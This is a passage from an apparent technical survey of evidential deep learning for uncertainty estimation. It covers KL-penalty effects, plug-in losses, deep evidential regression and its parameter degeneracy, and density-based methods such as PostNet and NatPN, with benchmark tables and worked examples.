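Their remedy adds the term −u · o_y to the loss when the logit o_y of the correct class is negative. This gives that logit a gradient of −u, which is −1 when there is no evidence and approaches zero as evidence grows. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

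| Dataset | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 33.1% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 90.6% |

Replacing ReLU accounts for almost all of the improvement. The added term matters more when the KL penalty is strong. With a penalty weight of 1 on CIFAR-100, the ordinary evidential network fell to 34.3% accuracy, while the version with the added term kept about 70%. The version with the added term was badly underconfident, with an expected calibration error of 26.4%. The ordinary network's calibration error was 1.6%, because it gave nearly uniform predictions and was usually wrong.

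Removing the penalty is not a good solution either. Pandey and colleagues found that without it, vacuity was low on all the CIFAR-100 test images and stayed low even as they strengthened an adversarial attack. The penalty makes vacuity informative but removes useful training signal. Their added term restores some of that signal, but it does not depend on the number of training examples, so it does not make S grow with the dataset.

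### Ambiguity raises vacuity

Another problem is that the KL penalty removes evidence when a network misclassifies a training example, whether the error occurs because the network has seen too few similar examples or because the classes overlap.

Suppose that inputs that look alike belong equally often to two classes. By symmetry, the best output is Dir(a, a) for some a. Averaged over the two labels, the squared-error loss is 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2) and the KL penalty is ln a − 1 + 1/a. With the full penalty weight of 1, the total loss is lowest at a = 1.12. S is then 2.24 and the vacuity is 0.89, close to the value of 1 that results when the network outputs no evidence. With a weight of 0.1, the best a is 2.8 and the vacuity is 0.36.

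The number of examples does not appear in this calculation because both parts of the loss are sums over the training set. Doubling the data doubles both parts and leaves the minimum unchanged. Later theoretical work proved more generally that losses of this kind fix S in advance. For an input that always has the same label, the penalty disappears once all the evidence supports the correct class, and the loss keeps falling as S grows, so S can increase with longer training on the same dataset.

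*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* provides evidence of this coupling from 90 LeNet models trained on MNIST. It compared the average uncertainty for each digit with its recall, the share of its images classified correctly. The correlation was −0.9975, so digits misclassified more often had higher uncertainty. The correlation was −0.40 for prior networks and −0.49 for a version of evidential learning that generates its own outliers.

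The same study tried to predict the class of an input from S alone. On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, this gave 94.3% accuracy, about the same as the evidential network's 94.0%. S was nearly constant within each class. A score that measured only unfamiliarity should not reveal whether a review is positive. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where S alone identified the digit 38% of the time, compared with 15% for a prior network. The study proposes the KL penalty as the cause, but the other two methods were also trained on outliers, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty.

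### Plug-in losses and the softmax classifier

Several later methods remove parts of the original loss, including two described in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026). R-EDL (2024) drops the variance term and makes the constant added to the evidence adjustable. The Re-EDL paper (2025) argues that leaving out the KL penalty improves OOD detection.

Hayta and colleagues replace a loss averaged over the Dirichlet with the loss at the mean prediction, which they call a plug-in loss. For the squared error in the earlier example, this keeps the 0.097 and drops the 0.031. They prove that for smooth losses the difference between the two losses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/S, and that the same holds for cross-entropy if the probability of the correct class stays above a fixed minimum. If the evidence is the exponential of the logits and nothing is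 added to it, the plug-in cross-entropy loss gives the ordinary softmax classifier.

They tested these losses on recordings of 30 spoken words, all from the same source as the training data. They ranked the recordings by either the entropy of the mean prediction or vacuity. For each network, they set a rejection threshold at which 99.9% of accepted predictions were correct, then measured the share of all recordings that the network accepted and classified correctly.

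| Training method | Ranked by entropy | Ranked by vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with KL penalty | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Evidential cross-entropy with KL penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Evidential cross-entropy without KL penalty | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Plug-in cross-entropy, evidence plus 1 | 83.6% | 83.6% |

These are averages over five runs, and some of the vacuity results varied by more than 15 points. Even so, the best result came from an ordinary softmax network ranked by entropy. With the standard evidential loss, entropy and vacuity gave the same result, probably because the "+ 1" links them. If a network assigns almost no evidence to the wrong classes, the probability of its predicted class is 1 − (K − 1)/S, so S adds no information beyond the confidence. Without the KL penalty, vacuity did much worse, which fits the earlier observation that an averaged loss favours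 a large S on ambiguous inputs too.

A plug-in loss depends only on the class probabilities, so in the softmax version it does not directly control the Dirichlet strength S. When the method adds 1 to the evidence for each class, a confident prediction requires a large S, but additional examples do not raise S unless they change the predicted probabilities.

### A more flexible output

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, changed the shape of the output. Their network predicts a mixture of K Dirichlets:

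Σ_k p_k · Dir(α + τ·e_k)

Here e_k is a vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, so component k has an extra concentration τ on class k. The network outputs α, the weights p_k and τ. The loss is the expected squared error plus the squared error of p, with no KL penalty. For a digit that could be a 7 or a 9, the density can have one peak near each class. Malinin and Gales had treated this shape as a fault for ambiguous inputs because it resembles disagreement. Yoon and Kim's own measure of epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the class probabilities, is also high for this shape. Yoon and Kim wanted ambiguous digits to score between clear digits and unfamiliar images, and they report that the digits did.

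They measured OOD detection with the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the sizes of the two image sets. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, their method scored 91.2%, compared with 79.1% for standard evidential learning. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 88.4%, barely above the 88.2% of DAEDL, an earlier variant that uses the density of the training features.

Another test used a digit set with many ambiguous images for training and pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Standard evidential learning scored 92.2%, ordinary softmax confidence 98.1% and the flexible version 99.8%. When Yoon and Kim fixed p and τ to make the output an ordinary Dirichlet, the score was still 97.9%. Most of the gain over standard evidential learning therefore came from something other than the flexible distribution, perhaps the exponential evidence function, the missing KL penalty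 or the spectral normalization they also introduced.

Yoon and Kim tested whether epistemic uncertainty falls with more data by training on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaging the uncertainty over a fixed test set. It fell steadily for their method but not for standard evidential learning or DAEDL. This is encouraging, but the variance can fall while S stays the same. In an ordinary two-class Dirichlet with S = 30, moving the mean from 60/40 to 95/5 reduces the summed variance from 0.015 to 0.003. More training data usually makes predictions more confident, so the test does not establish that S grew. No term in the loss counts examples, and Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method still relies on external regularization to control epistemic uncertainty.

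### Limiting evidence for the correct class

The original penalty does not limit evidence for the correct class. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that networks therefore learn larger features and weights, which produce large evidence even for noise. They derive a different loss from variational inference, a method that fits a simple distribution to an intractable Bayesian posterior. The new loss has a KL penalty, with weight β, on the evidence for every class. For the evidence (8, 0, 0), this penalty is 2.12β, whereas the original penalty was zero.

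Their other change limits evidence through the output layer. The network learns a prototype vector for each class and computes the evidence from the cosine of the angle between the prototype and the input's feature vector:

e_k = softplus(γ · (cosine − m))

The cosine is at most 1, so the evidence for any class cannot exceed softplus(γ(1 − m)), where γ and m are learned in training. A long feature vector no longer produces more evidence than a short one in the same direction.

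Trained on CIFAR-10, this method reached an AUROC of 93.6% against SVHN, compared with 80.4% for standard evidential learning and 87.3% for an ensemble of five. Against CIFAR-100 it reached 87.6%, almost the same as Re-EDL's 87.4%. The differences were much larger on medical images. When trained on blood cells and tested with abdominal scans as OOD inputs, standard evidential learning scored 15.3%, meaning it usually assigned more evidence to the scans than to the blood cells. The new method scored 77.5% and the ensemble 51.3%.

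The baselines in these tests were weak. The softmax and standard evidential networks, trained for at most 30 epochs, reached only about 82% to 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Pandey and colleagues reached 95% with evidential networks of the same architecture, ResNet-18. The flexible version also did worse here than in its own paper. It scored 82.2% against SVHN, less than two points above standard evidential learning.

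The new penalty gives S a finite optimum even for the clearest input. With three classes and β = 0.5, the value Tang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the loss for an input that always has the same label is lowest at about Dir(2.3, 1, 1). There, S is 4.3 and the vacuity is 0.69, however many examples the network has seen. Tang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between training and test error that tightens as the training set grows, but the proof assumes a fixed ceiling on total evidence.

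## Evidential deep learning for regression

Regression has no class probabilities for a Dirichlet to describe, so *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019; NeurIPS 2020) replaces the Dirichlet with a distribution over the mean and variance of the target. The method needs no outlier data or repeated sampling. It has separate formulas for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the training data determine only their sum.

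### Four outputs

An older method, mean-variance estimation, trains a network to output the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian for each input. The variance represents noise in the data, but nothing in the output shows how well the data determine μ and σ² themselves. Amini and colleagues treated both as unknown:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

y ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The joint distribution of μ and σ² is a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Like the Dirichlet, it keeps its form when Bayes' rule updates it with new observations. The network outputs its four parameters. γ is the predicted value, ν acts as the number of imagined observations behind the mean, α reflects the number behind the variance, and β sets the scale of the variance. Softplus functions keep ν and β positive and α above 1. Both kinds of uncertainty then follow directly:

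aleatoric = E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)

epistemic = Var[μ] = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by ν, just as the variance of an average falls with the number of measurements.

Averaging over μ and σ² gives the target y a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It is centred at γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared scale of β(1 + ν) / (να). Its variance is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of this density at the observed target.

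The likelihood alone gave overconfident estimates, so Amini and colleagues added a penalty. They could not copy the one from classification, because the KL divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. There is also no finite list of wrong answers from which to remove evidence. Their regularizer multiplies the absolute error by the total evidence:

λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

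An accurate prediction with a lot of evidence incurs little penalty, while reducing the evidence for an inaccurate prediction lowers its penalty. If λ is too large, the uncertainty is inflated, and Amini and colleagues list the need to tune λ as one of the method's main limitations.

### Results on curves, tables and depth maps

Amini and colleagues first trained a network on noisy points from the curve y = x³ with x between −4 and 4. Its epistemic uncertainty grew when they tested it beyond that range, out to −6 and 6. They then compared the method with dropout and an ensemble, each using five forward passes, on nine standard datasets from the UCI repository. The evidential network had a lower average negative log-likelihood than the ensemble on seven datasets, and the ensemble's was lower by 0.02 or less on the other two. On the protein dataset, the evidential network scored 2.63, the ensemble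 2.83 and dropout 2.89. Dropout had the smallest prediction error on six of the nine datasets. The evidential network took about 1 millisecond per prediction and the ensemble about 3.5.

In a larger experiment, networks trained on more than 27,000 indoor images estimated the depth of every pixel in a photograph. The researchers built confidence intervals from each method's uncertainty and checked how often the true depth fell inside. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. On outdoor driving scenes, the evidential network's uncertainty rose about as clearly as the baselines' did. It also rose steadily as the researchers added stronger adversarial noise to the indoor images, although they did not test attacks designed to keep the uncertainty low.

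### Different parameters, the same fit

In *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert and Lavin (2021) pointed out that the likelihood cannot determine all four outputs. The Student-t distribution depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so a change in β can offset a change in ν and leave the density the same at every target value. The following settings all have α = 2 and β(1 + ν)/ν = 2.

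| β | ν | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total variance | Evidence, 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

All three settings fit any dataset equally well, but they attribute 90%, 50% and 10% of the variance to lack of knowledge. More training examples would not help to choose between them, because each example adds the same amount to the loss under all three.

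The regularizer does distinguish between them, but not by how much the network has learned. It depends on ν but not β, so for any nonzero error it decreases as ν decreases. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the loss can therefore keep falling as ν goes to zero and β adjusts, whatever the data. In that limit, all the variance counts as epistemic.

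The good likelihood scores on the UCI tables are consistent with this flaw, because they measure how well the Student-t distribution fits as a whole. A network could get the same scores with any of the splits in the table.

### Why the score still ranks inputs usefully

Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 50 networks, each trained on 1,000 points with a noise standard deviation of 3. As in the original, epistemic uncertainty was high outside the training range. But the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7, when it should have been a constant 3. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the networks had learned the noise level but treated most of it as epistemic uncertainty. α settled near 2, although Gaussian noise should push it towards infinity. These figures imply a ν of no more than about 0.03, which would make over 95% of the variance epistemic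 even in the middle of the training data.

Meinert and colleagues attribute the useful ranking to how training proceeds. The regularizer pushes ν down with a force proportional to the current error. Early in training, errors are largest where the network is slow to fit the curve, so ν drops fastest there. Once the fit is good, the errors are small and ν barely changes. Its final value at each point therefore largely reflects how quickly the network converged there. They conclude that only relative differences in the epistemic score are informative, and they call the method a heuristic.

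The Student-t likelihood happens to slow the fall of ν. Because β, ν and α jointly set the width of the distribution, the optimizer cannot easily lower ν until that width is about right, and by then the errors are small. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to likelihoods that did not contain ν, ν quickly fell to zero within machine precision, even with a very small penalty weight.

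Convergence speed is an imperfect proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because noisy targets also cause large errors. Meinert and colleagues trained networks on a flat line with one narrow spike and made the noise ten times stronger to the right of the spike. The networks fitted the spike poorly, so epistemic uncertainty should have been high there and similar on both sides. With the original regularizer, it differed between the two sides because it included some of the noise.

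Meinert and colleagues also reran the depth experiment with the original code. The published epistemic score was almost identical to the width of the Student-t distribution, which would normally represent noise. This may explain the good calibration result, since intervals based on epistemic uncertainty alone should be too narrow whenever the targets are noisy. Plain mean-variance estimation, which has no evidential component, also separated indoor from outdoor images. Longer training improved the separation, though calibration worsened somewhat. They suggest that the predicted width greatly overestimates the noise where a network fits poorly. If the true noise is small, this overestimate makes the width a workable warning signal.

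### Attempts at repair

Meinert and colleagues proposed using the Student-t width as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. The width is the same for all three settings in the table, so the data can determine it. But 1/√ν takes the values 3, 1 and 0.33, so the epistemic part remains as arbitrary as before. On the depth task, 1/√ν was also less useful than the original score. They also divided the error in the regularizer by the predicted width, so that noise alone would not lower the evidence. A simplified loss that combined this change with a Gaussian likelihood made the uncertainty around the spike symmetric, but its results varied more between training runs. They acknowledge that none of these changes fundamentally fixes the problem, and suspect that the problem affects any network that learns a second-order distribution purely by minimizing a loss. They still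 consider the heuristic valuable when the only decision is whether to hand a case to a person.

Meinert and Lavin had earlier suggested removing the spare degree of freedom by fixing the ratio between 2α and ν in advance. The likelihood then determines every output, so the regularizer becomes unnecessary. However, the chosen ratio sets the overall balance between the two uncertainties, and the estimate of ν now depends on α, which describes how heavy the tails of the targets are. Heavy-tailed noise would keep α low and the epistemic share high, however many examples the network had seen. In Meinert and Lavin's simulations, estimates of the tail parameter were biased for small samples.

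*ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing images from computed tomography (CT) scans, takes a related approach. Its network predicts the number, mean and spread of a set of imagined observations, and Bayes' rule converts these into the four parameters. Each imagined observation adds 1 to ν and 1/2 to α, so the two parameters are again linked, but the number of imagined observations is still only a pseudo-count.

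*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different fault, which is that the gradient for α almost vanishes when α is close to 1. Pandey and colleagues found a similar problem in classification, for examples without evidence. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues add −|y − γ| · o to the loss, where o is the raw network output from which α is computed. The new term raises α most where the error is largest, which works against the original penalty on evidence, and it does not help separate β from ν.

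Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, resolved the ambiguity by bringing in a separate measurement. In CT imaging, the physics of the noise is well understood, so a researcher can simulate the same scan many times with fresh noise. Wang first trained a reconstruction network with the Student-t likelihood alone and froze it. He then measured how much its output varied across repeated scans and trained an extra output to predict this variance from a single scan. If V is the total variance and u the measured aleatoric part, the missing parameters are

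β = (α − 1)u,  ν = u / (V − u)

For example, with α = 2 and V = 2, a measured u of 1.8 gives β = 1.8 and ν = 9, as in the last row of the table. On 30 simulated objects, the predicted aleatoric variance had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.95 with references from 400 repeated scans. The experiment used small synthetic images and a single training run, and Wang had no true values to check the epistemic part against. That part is what remains after subtraction, so it may include detail that the scan never captured and more training data could not restore.

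### Tests in physics and other applications

Applied researchers differ in how they treat the two outputs. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) uses the standard formulas and describes the epistemic part as uncertainty that shrinks with relevant data, though the loss does not guarantee this decrease. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a study of networks for particle physics, notes the degeneracy in the parameters.

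Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Deep Regression for Universal Density Functional Theory Hamiltonian Models*, avoided the problem by using only the total variance, which the likelihood does determine. Their network predicts the Hamiltonian of a crystal, a matrix from which physicists calculate the energies of its electrons. The usual calculation is slow, so they wanted to know which predictions to verify with it. They trained four methods on 4,000 crystals and tested them on 500. The evidential score ranked the errors about as well as disagreement within an ensemble of four networks, and better than dropout or mean-variance estimation. Of the four methods, it was the best at identifying the worst tenth of predictions, but the ensemble was the most accurate.

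Liu and colleagues then trained the evidential network on 43,915 crystals and tested it on 5,478 others. The rank correlation between uncertainty and squared error was 0.81, and the AUROC for identifying the tenth of predictions with the largest errors was 89.8%. Removing the 15% of crystals with the most uncertain predictions cut the mean squared error from 1.47 to 0.62 eV². On 636 crystals that a generative model had proposed, the correlation was still 0.74. Liu and colleagues say the interpretation of the separate aleatoric and epistemic parts is still debated, and they did not validate either part.

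Even the total variance can mislead when the target has several likely values. For example, viewers often skip a video at once or watch it to the end, so a distribution with one peak can be centred on a value that almost never occurs. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), from researchers at Google, tested this on two datasets of video viewing and one of ride sharing. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for evidential regression, an ordinary ensemble that uses five times the compute, and the paper's own single-pass method based on quantiles.

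| Dataset | Evidential | Ensemble | Quantile method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat (video) | 2.14 | 2.15 | 1.96 |
| KuaiRec (video) | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Uber (rides) | 2.84 | 2.71 | 1.78 |

Evidential regression roughly matched or beat the ensemble on the video datasets and did worse on the rides dataset. An ensemble of quantile networks also beat the ordinary ensemble on all three datasets, so much of the gap comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

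## Posterior networks and density-based evidence counts

A network that outputs evidence directly can assign any amount of it to an input unlike the training data, because the loss does not cover such inputs. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, pointed out that the total evidence over all possible inputs has no upper limit, so it can far exceed the number of training examples. They proposed computing the evidence from the density of the training data instead. A probability density integrates to 1, so it cannot be high everywhere. An input in a region with few training examples gets little evidence, and training needs no outlier set.

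### From density to evidence

The PostNet model first passes the input through an encoder, a network that reduces it to a vector z of a few numbers. The space of these vectors, called the latent space, is a deliberately small feature space. For each class k, a separate model then estimates the density p(z | k) of that class's training examples in the latent space.

These density models are normalizing flows. A normalizing flow is an invertible function that maps z to a vector u, trained so that u follows a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. If g is the Gaussian density, the density at z is

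p(z) = g(u) · |det(∂u/∂z)|

The determinant measures how much the function stretches space around z, and including it keeps the density's integral at 1 however flexible the function is. Charpentier and colleagues mostly used a simple type called a radial flow, which adds only 80 parameters per class.

The concentration for class k is the flat prior's value of 1 plus a pseudo-count:

α_k = 1 + N_k · p(z | k)

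N_k is the number of training examples in class k. Suppose class A has 1,000 training examples and classes B and C have 500 each. The table shows the output at three points in the latent space.

| Position of z | Densities for A, B, C | Dirichlet | S | Probabilities | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near A | 0.15, 0.002, 0 | Dir(151, 2, 1) | 154 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.006 |
| Between A and B | 0.04, 0.04, 0 | Dir(41, 21, 1) | 63 | 65%, 33%, 2% | 0.015 |
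| Far from all three | 0.00001 each | Dir(1.01, 1.005, 1.005) | 3.02 | 33% each | 0.264 |

The point between A and B gets a divided prediction but keeps a large S, as an ambiguous but familiar input should. The distant point gets almost exactly the flat prior. Doubling the number of examples in every class, with the densities unchanged, would raise S to 305 near A and 123 between A and B, but only to 3.04 far away. The evidential losses for classification have no comparable term for the number of examples.

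The pseudo-count is still not a true count, because the formula leaves out volume. The expected number of examples near a point is the density times N_k times the volume of the neighbourhood. Halving both coordinates of a two-dimensional latent space therefore multiplies every density, and so the evidence, by four with the same data. Because the encoder and the flows train together, training can change S by rescaling the latent space. Charpentier and colleagues place batch normalization after the encoder to stabilize training. This standardizes the spread of each coordinate, but the encoder can still pack each class more tightly.

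### Expected cross-entropy and an entropy bonus

For an example with label y, the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet, minus a bonus for a spread-out Dirichlet:

L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) − λ · H(Dir(α))

H is the differential entropy. In the example above, an input from class A has an expected cross-entropy of 0.020 if the encoder places it near A and 1.49 if the encoder places it far away. Training therefore raises each class's density where its examples lie, which forces that density down elsewhere.

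The entropy bonus favours flat outputs, but Charpentier and colleagues gave it a weight of 10⁻⁵ and found that the results depended little on the weight. The flat Dirichlet has about 6.8 nats more entropy than Dir(151, 2, 1), which at this weight lowers the training loss by 0.00007. The drop in evidence far from the data therefore comes almost entirely from the normalized density. Later work showed that the training loss is equivalent to several other evidential losses and shares their theoretical faults.

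An ablation on Sensorless Drive, a table of motor measurements, supports this reading. Charpentier and colleagues measured OOD detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with S as the score and classes left out of training as the OOD data. The full model reached 88.7%. Replacing the Bayesian loss with ordinary cross-entropy reduced AUPR to 82.6%, and fitting the flows to an already trained encoder reduced it to 71.8%. Removing the flows reduced it to 31.2%, but accuracy also fell from 98.0% to 55.4%, so that version had failed to learn the task itself.

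### PostNet's results

On the same Sensorless Drive test, an ensemble scored 50.6% and a prior network trained with the reverse KL scored 38.1%. Trained on MNIST, PostNet scored 94.6% against KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and 97.2% against Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), while the prior network scored 53.8% and 72.2%. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with the VGG16 architecture, PostNet scored 77.7%, Monte Carlo dropout 53.6% and the prior network 49.4%.

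The prior networks in these tests had only uniform noise as outliers. When Charpentier and colleagues gave the MNIST prior network Fashion-MNIST as its outlier set, it detected Fashion-MNIST perfectly and reached 78.1% on KMNIST. Malinin and Gales had used real photographs as outliers for CIFAR-10 and reported far better results on SVHN. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) attribute such conflicts between papers to architecture, because their own prior networks detected OOD images better after they removed the batch normalization layers.

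The probability of PostNet's predicted class also separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 better than S did, with all four encoder architectures that Charpentier and colleagues tried. It scored 80.2% compared with 77.7% for S with VGG16, and 72.2% compared with 57.7% with a small convolutional network. This probability falls towards 1/K as the evidence disappears, so users of a density-based network can detect unfamiliar images without checking its second-order output.

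PostNet's advantage was clearest on images with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of the 0 to 1 used in training. With the CIFAR-10 VGG16 model, it scored 99.3% on these, compared with 24.8% for the prior network. A simple check of the pixel range would also detect these images, but they are a practical example of the scaled-up inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

### One flow for classes, numbers and counts

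PostNet handles only classification and needs a flow for every class. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) removed both restrictions. Its model, NatPN, uses a single flow to estimate the overall density p(z) and a separate linear output layer to make the prediction. The evidence is n = N_H · p(z), where N_H is a fixed budget.

The prediction χ is an average statistic of n imagined observations. For classification, χ is the vector of class frequencies. For a normally distributed target, it contains the mean and the mean square, and for a Poisson-distributed count, it is the average count. These three distributions belong to the exponential family, for which Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average of such statistics:

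χ_post = (n₀ χ₀ + n χ) / (n₀ + n),  n_post = n₀ + n

χ₀ and n₀ describe the prior. In classification with n₀ = K and equal prior frequencies, the formula gives α_k = 1 + n χ_k.

For regression, Charpentier and colleagues set n₀ = 1, with a prior mean of 0 and a mean square of 100. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 2 and a mean square of 5, and so a variance of 1. With n = 99, the posterior mean is 1.98 and the mean square is 5.95, so the variance is 2.03. With n = 0.01, the mean is 0.02 and the variance is about 99, so the output is almost the same as the prior.

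The same scheme removes the spare degree of freedom in deep evidential regression. In that method's notation, NatPN sets both ν and 2α to n_post. This fixes their ratio, as Meinert and Lavin had suggested. The density then determines the amount of evidence.

The budget N_H weakens the link between evidence and the number of training examples. Charpentier and colleagues scale the budget with the dimension of the latent space because this helped the flow cover a larger volume. Doubling the dataset does not change the budget, so evidence at a point rises only if the estimated density there rises.

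They also proved a guarantee for the scaled-up inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem. If the density has bounded derivatives and the rows of the encoder's matrix in each linear region are linearly independent, then z goes to infinity as such an input grows, and the density at z tends to zero. The linear growth that makes a softmax network overconfident therefore removes NatPN's evidence. Like the theorem, the guarantee has little bearing on ordinary images.

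The table gives AUPR for classification. The score is the evidence for PostNet and NatPN, and the variance of the predictions for the ensemble.

| Training set | OOD inputs | Ensemble | PostNet | NatPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive | Classes left out | 32.6% | 92.6% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 82.5% | 79.2% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 74.2% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with unscaled pixels | 89.2% | 92.3% | 94.9% |

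NatPN's large lead on tabular data did not extend to ordinary images, where the ensemble was better on SVHN and slightly worse on faces. The ensemble was also more accurate on CIFAR-10 (90.0% versus 87.9%).

Charpentier and colleagues tested regression by predicting hourly bike rentals, with three seasons left out of training. On winter data, NatPN scored 55.0%, the ensemble 42.5% and deep evidential regression 17.2%. When they treated rentals as Poisson counts instead, NatPN scored 85.2% and the ensemble 83.9%, so the choice of target distribution mattered more than the choice between these two methods. For depth estimation, they trained on indoor photographs and used street scenes as OOD inputs. NatPN scored 93.2%, dropout 84.9% and evidential regression 62.7%, and the comparison did not include an ensemble.

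### What a small latent space leaves out

Estimating a density accurately takes many more examples as the number of dimensions grows, and PostNet performed worse in experiments when its latent space had too many dimensions. But a small latent space keeps mainly the information needed for the task. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a NatPN model trained to classify shapes, which would probably miss a change of colour. They accept this limitation and define OOD inputs relative to the task.

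Shen and colleagues observed a more serious failure when they trained PostNet with two latent dimensions. Uncertainty was high in the empty parts of the latent space, as intended, but the encoder placed OOD images among the training images, where the density was high. This is feature collapse, which no density model can correct afterwards. Shen and colleagues conclude that density models may fail even at moderate dimension, but their experiment does not test that claim, because they did not vary the dimension and the encoder caused the failure.

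They also compared PostNet with belief matching, which trains with essentially the same loss but outputs the concentrations directly. With mutual information as the score, belief matching trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 97.5% against SVHN and 87.4% against TinyImageNet, compared with 94.4% and 86.3% for PostNet. When both were trained on CIFAR-100, PostNet did better on SVHN (75.9% to 71.5%) but worse on TinyImageNet (64.4% to 71.4%). Belief matching's CIFAR-100 results varied by several points between runs, so these tests show no clear benefit from PostNet's density.

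NatPN did much worse, with an AUROC of 17.8% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Scoring the same models by differential entropy gave 67.0%. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the original NatPN results, and the training set-up may explain them as much as the method does.

### Bringing in the density after training

In later methods, researchers trained the classifier first and estimated the density afterwards. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, trained a network with the standard evidential loss, using exponentiated logits as concentrations without the usual "+ 1". They then fitted a Gaussian to the training features of each class and rescaled the logarithm of the combined density to a number s(x). The densest training example has s = 1 and the least dense has s = 0, and values outside this range are clipped. At prediction time, s(x) multiplies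 the logits o_k:

α_k = exp(s(x) · o_k)

For the logits (5, 1, 0), s = 1 gives Dir(148, 2.7, 1), s = 0.5 gives Dir(12.2, 1.6, 1) and s = 0 gives the flat Dir(1, 1, 1). The predicted probabilities are those of a softmax network with temperature 1/s(x), so this is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for every input. If all the logits are negative, however, lowering s raises every concentration towards 1, so S grows as the density falls.

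Trained on CIFAR-10 and scored by S, this method (DAEDL) had a higher AUPR than PostNet, with 85.5% versus 77.7% on SVHN and 88.2% versus 82.1% on CIFAR-100. Standard evidential learning scored between the two on both OOD datasets. DAEDL was also more accurate than PostNet, at 91.1% versus 84.9%. Ranking by the largest class probability gave nearly identical OOD results to ranking by S. The comparison did not include an ensemble, and Yoon and Kim took the baseline OOD scores from earlier papers.

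The rescaling discards the idea of a count, since s(x) shows only where an input falls within the range of training densities. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, restored the count:

α_k = 1 + n · p(x) · p(k | x)

Here n is the number of training examples, p(x) comes from a density model and p(k | x) comes from a classifier. By Bayes' rule, p(x) · p(k | x) equals p(k) · p(x | k), so in theory this count is the same as PostNet's pseudo-count. In practice, the method needs only one density model, which is trained separately from the classifier. The classifier can be any kind, including a random forest. Carlotti and colleagues proved that if both estimates converge to the true values as n grows, the Dirichlet concentrates on the true class probabilities. They leave guarantees for finite datasets to future work.

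For CIFAR-10, they fitted Gaussians to the 640-dimensional features of a large network, so a density score does not always need a tiny latent space. They also tested the method on spectra from the LAMOST telescope, using galaxies and quasars as training classes and stars as OOD inputs. The table shows AUROC averaged over four runs.

| Training set | OOD set | PostNet | DAEDL | Ensemble | Density-informed counts |
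|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KMNIST | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 83.2% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 77.6% | 86.1% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| LAMOST | Stars | 53.2% | 57.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% |

The new method nearly matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and did worse on the spectra. Its lead over the other density methods may come partly from better features, since its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, compared with 81.7% for PostNet and 88.8% for DAEDL.

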